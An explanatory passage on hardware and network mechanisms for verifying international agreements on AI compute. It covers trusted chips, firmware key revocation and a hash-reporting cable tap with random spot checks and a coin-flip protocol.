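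Researchers who study verification treat the problem as serious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most security situations but are "highly relevant" between states, and that building a datacentre both sides trust could take years of collaboration. The 2026 essay *If you can't trust then verify* reports that in decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust.

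Baker and colleagues think states could revoke the keys a chipmaker uses to approve firmware and give that authority to a verifier. This would protect against malicious updates but not sabotaged circuits, so they recommend several separate layers of evidence, including devices outside the chips that record network traffic or electricity use, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes equipment that fits existing datacentres and does not require a chip that both sides trust.

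Cankaya and colleagues have designed one such device. It sits on the cables that connect a datacentre to the outside world and sends the inspecting state a hash of everything that passes. The datacentre's owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a protected facility, which checks them against the declared work. If the owner has misreported a fraction f of the records, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is:

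1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 0.1% of the records misreported, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection.

The owner must also be sure that the device sends out only hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of every signal that goes to the inspectors. Some numbers in network traffic can be chosen freely and so could carry hidden messages. The device replaces them with random numbers that both sides help generate through a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side commits to a secret number by publishing its hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can choose the result.

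The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret computation out of the datacentre over the cables, but it would not directly prevent the computation itself. Inspectors would still have to guard the building against hidden connections and use other methods to find undeclared datacentres.
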